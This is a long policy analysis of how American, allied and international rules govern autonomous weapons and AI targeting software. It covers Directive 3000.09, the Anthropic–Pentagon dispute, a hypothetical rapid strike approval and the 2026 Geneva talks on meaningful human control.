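Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a second panel of three must approve it before units receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The officials ask whether the design allows for human judgement, whether it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed it. Before the second approval, they also want realistic tests that include enemy interference. If the algorithms, missions or targets later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. When developers update the software every few weeks, the definition of a substantial change determines how often that happens.

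Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which could include jamming.

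These weapons still have to pass tests and a legal review. The two defensive exemptions also cover only weapons that target equipment, such as missiles, not people. A Patriot battery guarding an airbase in automatic mode would seem to qualify. But this restriction protects people only if the weapon identifies its target correctly. In 2003, a Patriot misidentified a Tornado jet with two men aboard and destroyed it.

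The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that requires notification of such waivers. Horowitz said the directive also does not cover early research, which was the stage some of the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were at when he spoke.

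### Why targeting software largely escapes the directive

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to point out possible targets to operators or to prioritize selected targets. A target-ranking program built into a missile launcher therefore falls under the directive. The same program on a headquarters laptop probably does not, because it is hard to call it a weapon, even though it puts civilians in the same danger.

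CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that finds targets and directs attacks as a weapon system in its own right. General Donahue already talks about Maven that way. This definition needs a limit, because a program that summarises a division's order also contributes to the strikes that follow. It would be sensible to draw the line at software that nominates or ranks targets, since its errors can put a particular building on a target list.

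The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, apply to all of its AI, including systems that only give advice. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they use it. The relevant staff must understand the technology, and its methods and data sources must be open to audit. Central Command's statement that it did not know what Maven had contributed to its 2024 strikes is hard to reconcile with those requirements. But the principles set no minimum for how closely an officer must examine a recommendation, and they do not require three senior officials to confirm that a targeting program complies.

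### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline fell in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to what a commander must do.

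The memorandum suggests how the directive might be revised. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but demands that military AI be reliable and controllable, and says that AI can help minimise harm to civilians. Its passage on commanders' accountability is about free speech, privacy and the civil liberties of Americans, so people on a battlefield abroad would have to rely on its general requirement that AI systems follow the law. Agencies were also supposed to write a separate policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days. That policy could cover targeting software even if the directive still does not.

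Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. The Patriot shootdowns make both risks seem plausible.

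### Human responsibility in the defence bill

Congress has been drafting its own rules, which a defence secretary could not rewrite. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence authorisation bill with a long passage on autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes it as an attempt to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to let commanders "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had pressed for such a guarantee, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

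The practical requirements would probably matter more than that phrase. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. With such targeting records, Central Command could have said what Maven contributed in 2024, and a crew could learn from the failure reports that its system had already misidentified friendly aircraft elsewhere.

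The draft would also ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and order a study of how AI affects soldiers' essential skills. It would still let the armed forces use autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Much of the job of checking these systems would go to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

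The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the bill on 8 December. That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a section on standards for autonomous systems that shoot down small drones. The Senate committee's language on human responsibility will not bind commanders unless Congress enacts it.

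### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is reorganising itself to use more of these weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Creating it fully requires legislation, but according to an internal memo of 30 November, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The memo sets targets of a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and a first working version by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

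The approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. The mission statement does not mention human judgement, though it may not need to, because Directive 3000.09 applies to the whole department. But a commander whose success depends on speed and numbers has a reason to interpret the exemptions broadly, so much will depend on whether the officials who review weapons can still reject them.

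### Britain, China and Israel

British policy aims for "meaningful human control", achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study. JSP 936, a separate British rulebook on AI in defence, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight". For a British brigade commander, this is much the same as the American rule, because both let the amount of human involvement depend on the situation. The word "meaningful" does, however, give her critics grounds to challenge her. If she had no time to understand a target, she might claim that her involvement suited the context, but she would struggle to call her control meaningful. NATO's principles use the same words as the Pentagon's about judgement and care, and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply".

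The assurances in China's military newspaper about a human commander's final authority fit a 2021 position paper, in which the government said that weapon systems should remain under human control. In a 2024 joint statement that Keating mentions, China and the United States also agreed that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. None of these statements specifies how closely a Chinese officer must examine a recommendation before approving it, so he could meet a rule about final authority by signing whatever the program produced.

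The clearest public version of Israel's rule may be in its military's statement about Lavender, which says analysts must examine each target independently. As written, this is the most useful of the three countries' rules because it requires a specific step that an officer either took or skipped. If +972's sources described their shifts accurately, many officers skipped it, so even a precise rule needs someone to check that people follow it.

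### Google leaves Maven and later changes its policy

Companies have tried to set limits too. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's work on early image recognition for Maven. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise on weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together.

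The protest delayed the software and changed who built it, but did not stop it. Google's promise lasted less than seven years, and nobody outside the company had a vote on either decision.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers must let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use". This changed little for commanders, who already had to obey the law, but it left suppliers no room to forbid lawful uses. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon asked the company to remove both limits, and Liang reports that it refused.

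Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on autonomous weapons than their dispute suggests, and disagreed mainly about who gets to decide on their use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove important for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department did not want to build weapons that worked without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

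At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures, finding that the company would probably prove the government had punished it for speaking out. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. In June, The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* described the feud as ongoing.

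The June memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to every supplier. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not say this explicitly, but suppliers that set such limits may risk losing their contracts.

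Neither of Anthropic's limits covered decision support. An officer could use Maven with Claude to rank a thousand targets and approve each one at a glance without coming close to either limit.

### Who should set the limits

The best argument for a supplier's limits is that the company knows where its product fails. A crane maker states the maximum load, and a builder who exceeds it is responsible if the crane falls. Language models give inconsistent answers in simulated wars, and their developers are well placed to know how inconsistent. Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to use weapons only in ways that match their design and testing. If a developer says that a model is not ready to choose targets, the Pentagon's own rule requires it to consider that information.

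Suppliers' limits can also cover cases the law does not yet address. Terms that allow "any lawful use" protect people only as well as the law does, and American policy bans no particular autonomous weapon. A company that dislikes this can decline to sell, as companies do with other products, and the government can buy elsewhere or build its own.

One argument for leaving the decision to government is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers elect a company's chief executive. A company may also misjudge an operation whose details are secret, or change its terms when its owners or finances change. Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons, and people who approved of the promise had no way to keep it in force. Company control could also be dangerous in battle, because soldiers who relied on a model might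 die if the supplier switched it off.

That danger justifies less than the Pentagon asked for. It is a good reason to forbid remote shutdown and to require companies to state their limits before anyone depends on the product, but a weak reason to punish a company that stated its limits in its contract. The accountability argument is stronger, but it works best when elected representatives have made a decision. When the Pentagon confronted Anthropic, Congress had passed no law on how much human control an autonomous weapon needs, so the choice was between one company's terms and one department's policy. A statute like the Senate committee's draft would give suppliers less reason to write their own rules and would bind them all equally.

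### Twenty seconds

Suppose that targeting software at a divisional headquarters recommends a missile strike on a building it has classified as an enemy drone workshop. The screen shows 91 per cent confidence and a three-week-old satellite picture. Nobody is under attack and the workshop will still be there tomorrow, but a major reads the entry, approves the strike and moves on to the next one within 20 seconds.

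| Rule | Does it apply? | Do the 20 seconds breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | To the missile, but probably not to the software | No. An operator selected the target |
| Pentagon AI ethical principles | Yes | Arguably, if this was less than "appropriate" care |
| Senate committee's draft | Not law | Probably not. It would require records and a way to intervene |
| British policy | If the major is British | Arguably, since the context left plenty of time |
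| China's public statements | If the major is Chinese | No. A person had the final say |
| Israel's stated rule | If the major is Israeli | Yes, unless an analyst had already examined the target independently |
| Anthropic's two limits | If the software uses Claude on those terms | No. A person approved the strike |
| International humanitarian law | Yes | Only if nobody had taken feasible steps to verify the target |

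The rule in the last row matters most because it binds every army. Whether the attack complied with it depends on the checks made before the major sat down. If analysts had spent two days on the workshop and a lawyer had reviewed their work, she was only giving final approval in those 20 seconds, and a colonel may take no longer to sign a careful staff's plan. If hers was the only human check, the attack probably broke the law, because someone could have sent a drone to take a new picture. If the target had been a missile heading for the headquarters, there might have been less than 20 seconds to decide.

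Suppose engineers make one change, so that the missile launches unless the major objects within 20 seconds. She sees the same entry for the same length of time, but the system is now an autonomous weapon under the directive. Because it isn't defending anything, senior officials must approve it before development and again before use. The Pentagon is right to worry about a system that launches when no one objects. But no senior official has to examine the first arrangement, which is no safer if the major approves everything out of habit.

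A minimum review time would be easy to write into a rule, but a bored officer could let the clock run while looking at something else. A better rule would require whoever approves a strike to record which source other than the software confirmed the target, and how old that information was. Under that rule, the major would have had to leave the line blank or ask for a new picture. The Senate committee's draft comes close, but the records it describes cover the machine's data and logic, not what the person checked.

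## International talks on human control of weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces and a company's limits bind only its customers, so a rule for every army would have to come from a treaty. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to draft a text by the end of 2028, but they did not decide whether it would be binding.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

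Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and power to be responsible for an attack. The phrase comes from Article 36, a small British group that works on weapons law, which in 2013 called for a legal duty to keep every individual attack under such control. The group argued that pressing a fire button because a computer had suggested it wasn't enough. The people behind an attack would need adequate information, including why a particular object had been identified as a target. One of them would have to act to start the attack, and they would have to answer for the result. The major who took 20 seconds to approve a strike on a drone workshop would meet the last two conditions, but probably not the requirement for adequate information.

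The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because governments could endorse it without agreeing on how much control was meaningful. The United States preferred the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its own directive. By 2025 the chair of the Geneva talks was using the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. This term combined words that several governments favoured and left out "meaningful".

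### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, member states held three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 they agreed that human responsibility for decisions to use force "must be retained" (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). Hardly any government could object to that wording, because it doesn't specify what the responsible person has to do.

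In 2023 states gave the group the more concrete task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so governments that wanted opposite outcomes could work on the same draft. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised that draft over 30 days of formal meetings in three years. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

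The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called the result "monumental", but Austria's delegate said it was "quite below our expectations".

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments had never agreed on what an autonomous weapon system is, so the definition in paragraph 25 of the report is an achievement. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, examines its wording. Under the report's definition, such a system consists of at least one weapon and the technology that works with it. Together they can find a target, choose it and attack it, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

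Before the group adopted the paragraph, In den Bosch put his interpretation of it on record, according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations. He said a system should be judged by its capabilities, regardless of what its designers intended it for. He also explained that an exception for a "specific group of targets" covers a group picked out by the people planning or carrying out the attack. The exception does not apply if the system chooses its own targets from within a category.

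This draws the line in much the same place as the American directive does. The colonel's attack drone would seem to fall outside the definition when sent at the four howitzers in the orchard, and inside it when released over the valley. But a drone with a setting for each mission is still capable of the second when its crew chooses the first. Because the definition emphasizes capability, a strict reading would make such a drone an autonomous weapon all the time, which is hard to reconcile with the exception. This ambiguity will matter to armies because many new drones can probably carry out both kinds of mission.

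### "Control and human judgment"

The paragraph on human control was the part of the draft closest to what Article 36 had asked for. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered three days before the report's adoption, lists what the draft then contained:

- Oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a person could assess whether an attack met legal obligations and ethical considerations.
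- Limits on the weapon's use, such as its types of target, area, duration and number of attacks.
- Assurance that only a human could change the system's targets and mission parameters.
- A way to deactivate or neutralise the system.

Human Rights Watch also asked that "human" modify both "judgment" and "control". Delegates who later described the agreed text spoke of "control and human judgment", where "human" modifies only "judgment". The difference matters because software can also control a weapon. A drone whose program keeps it inside a set area is under control in the ordinary engineering sense, even if nobody is watching it.

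In den Bosch summarised the result at a preparatory meeting in September, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specify how people exercise them. Italy's delegate added that people may do so "directly or indirectly". A commander could therefore exercise judgement indirectly by choosing the valley and the hour for a drone's mission, long before the drone selected a howitzer as its target.

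Some of the practical detail was lost in the final week. France's delegate said the missing elements included legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Austria said a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate, by contrast, praised the same paragraphs for "critical advances in our collective thinking".

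The remaining text may require little more of a commander than the law already does. On the last day, Türkiye's delegate put on record that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Other governments can read the text more strictly. But a general duty to exercise enough judgement to obey the law is hard to enforce separately from the law itself, whereas an investigator could check whether a weapon had changed its own target list.

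The draft's references to preventing and mitigating bias, which Human Rights Watch welcomed, raise a similar problem. Bias can mean that a program mistakes one group of people for fighters more often than another, which engineers can reduce with better data. Automation bias is the operator's tendency to trust the program too much, and better data may even make it worse. In den Bosch mentioned a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding a key component of meaningful human control. Such understanding would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, but it would not have given them a second source of information.

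### What the Red Cross would ban and restrict

The International Committee of the Red Cross thought the draft strong enough to start negotiations but wanted any treaty to include two additional rules, which it set out in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

The first proposal is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any system that is set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violating the law. Soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering would be at risk as well as civilians. The ICRC also fears that criminals and armed groups would get hold of these weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force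 only as a last resort.

The second rule would restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. Many other lawful targets are military only because of how they are being used at the time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning but is carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but it was dropped before the final session.

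Under this rule, an autonomous drone in the colonel's battle could still search for and attack howitzers. It could not attack a farmhouse in which the enemy had set up a radio, because a farmhouse becomes a military objective only through its use. It also could not look for soldiers, so no such weapon would decide whether to attack the man in the bath. This would answer the restraint argument in its strongest case, because decisions about individual soldiers would stay with people who can feel empathy for them. The rule wouldn't save the gun crew beside the howitzer, since it restricts only what the weapon looks for.

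Neither rule protects anyone from a misidentification like the Patriot's in 2003. The ban would protect the most people in infantry fighting, where the targets are mostly human, but it would also put armies at the greatest disadvantage there. A government that expects its enemy to ignore the ban has an obvious reason to refuse it.

### Public conscience as a legal argument

The legal basis for the dignity argument is mainly the Martens Clause, which applies where no treaty covers a case. Campaigners argue that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons and that the public finds them abhorrent, so states must act. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called the weapons "morally repugnant" since 2018, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). He wanted a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit autonomous weapons that work without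 human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war.

Governments that oppose a treaty answer that existing law is sufficient without an appeal to conscience. Russia told the September meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It added that these weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm, which is a version of Arkin's argument.

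The Martens Clause has a mixed record in outlawing weapons. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the judges did not conclude that nuclear weapons were illegal in every circumstance, though few weapons trouble the public conscience more. The clause is therefore probably more useful as a reason to negotiate a ban than as a substitute for one.

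The evidence on public conscience is also less clear than campaigners suggest. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons, but someone can want controls without thinking that a machine's decision wrongs the person it kills. The experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues suggested that much of the opposition may be about errors.

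Dignity has become less prominent in the drafting. The draft had asked the chain of command to assess ethical considerations, but Panama said the adopted report lacked them. Even the ICRC, which mentions ethical concerns, defends its proposed ban on targeting people mostly by pointing to likely violations of the law. This is a sensible tactic, because a diplomat who doesn't believe in a right not to be killed by a machine may still worry about soldiers who are trying to surrender. But a machine that complied better with the law could weaken the argument about violations without weakening Heyns's argument about dignity.

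### The vote in October and the conference in November

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) made the most ambitious proposal for the next stage. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Austria had argued in September that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussions would settle nothing that ten years of them had not. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to at most five days if states wouldn't negotiate.

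Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who led the subject at the conference, proposed a slower version, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. A vote in New York six days later, on 29 October, seemed to help. The General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) gives the count as 163 in favour and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

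The vote overstated support for a treaty because the resolution again referred only to "an instrument". A better guide is the Stop Killer Robots campaign's tally from the middle of the November conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. That is still a large majority of the CCW's 128 members, but consensus requires all of them.

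The conference ran overnight, ending shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. According to JURIST, states gave the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They put off the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. The group will recommend which of the two to adopt.

Accounts differ on who was mainly responsible. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting, puts the blame on Russia. A Swissinfo report, excerpted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), names the United States among the opponents. The two governments did not give quite the same reasons:

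| | What it wants | Why |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms, and more expert work over several years | States have not settled how existing law applies to these weapons, or when a modified system needs a new review |
| Russia | Discussion without new prohibitions | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own methods of human control |
| China | A mandate that everyone can accept | Supports continued development of rules within the CCW, by consensus |
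| The seven states | A binding protocol, quickly | National interpretations will diverge, and talks without a deadline have run their course |
| Stop Killer Robots | A binding protocol within a year | Anything less would be "a meaningless waste of resources" |

The American position has some merit, because nobody has settled when a software update turns a weapon into a new one, and a treaty that got this wrong would be hard to amend. But American delegates weakened their case by also resisting some of the detail that would have answered such questions. Løvold writes that they and the Russians deleted or watered down widely supported provisions in September. A person familiar with those talks described them to The Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts".

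China's position is the least clear. It did not vote against the October resolution, and in September it spoke of "consensus-based negotiations", but only when discussing the next mandate. By insisting on consensus, China can support the general idea of rules while other states block specific proposals.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward". It was a step forward in one respect, because the new mandate is meant to produce an instrument, while the old one produced only elements of one. But the drafting will still proceed by consensus, so a government that would not accept a treaty in 2026 can refuse it again in 2028.

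Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither. Such a treaty would not bind the armies with the most advanced weapons, though it might make the weapons disreputable and harder to buy. Opponents seem to take that possibility seriously. Russia called discussion elsewhere "counterproductive", and India warned against parallel rules and the "stigmatization" of new technology. Even South Africa, which wanted negotiations, argued for keeping them in the CCW.

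### Promises outside Geneva

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of commitments that the endorsing governments do not regard as legally binding. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not Russia or China. Endorsing governments agree to test military AI for clearly defined uses, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias.

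The training promise is one of the few international commitments that mention the problem Holbrook and colleagues measured. An army could easily keep it nominally by giving its officers an hour of slides about automation bias, and then ask them to approve a target every 20 seconds. No outsider inspects the training, and a country that breaks its promise faces no legal consequence.

The 2024 statement by the United States and China is narrower still. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Peru that November, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to want anything else, so they gave up little by agreeing. The statement covers only the decision itself, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it, such as the false alarm Petrov received in 1983.

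### Whether the draft rules reach a target list

The Geneva definition mostly excludes software that advises people, even though most of the harm that investigators and journalists have linked to military AI so far involves such software. The definition covers a system only if it can engage a target without a human operator's intervention. In the Minab strike, by contrast, officers wrote the coordinates and a commander approved the attack. UNODA likewise separates autonomous weapons from AI in an "assistance role", such as a program that draws an operator's attention to objects on a screen.

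Sari nevertheless argues that, under the agreed text, analysis software could be part of an autonomous weapon system because it is capable of feeding information to one. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The agreed text requires only that the components operate together, as they may in a modern network where one sensor spots a target, a program elsewhere checks it, and the nearest launcher fires. In den Bosch said that the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts it.

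If Sari is right, the rules would cover a target-ranking program when it passes targets to a drone that launches itself, but not when it passes them to a major who approves every one. A treaty on every program that contributes to an attack would have to deal with maps, radios and weather forecasts, and states that can't agree about weapons are unlikely to agree about those. These are reasons to draw the line there, even though it looks arbitrary.

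The Political Declaration covers decision support but isn't binding, and the Geneva instrument, which may become binding, will probably exclude most decision support. For now, an officer with a target list has the same legal duties as before.

Under Sari's reading, software that counted as a component of a weapon might need a legal review before an army used it, even without a new treaty. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the British group takes its name, already requires member states to review the legality of new weapons. Lawyers could then ask, before a war, how the program treats an entry that nobody has checked for ten years. The United States is not a party to the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules.
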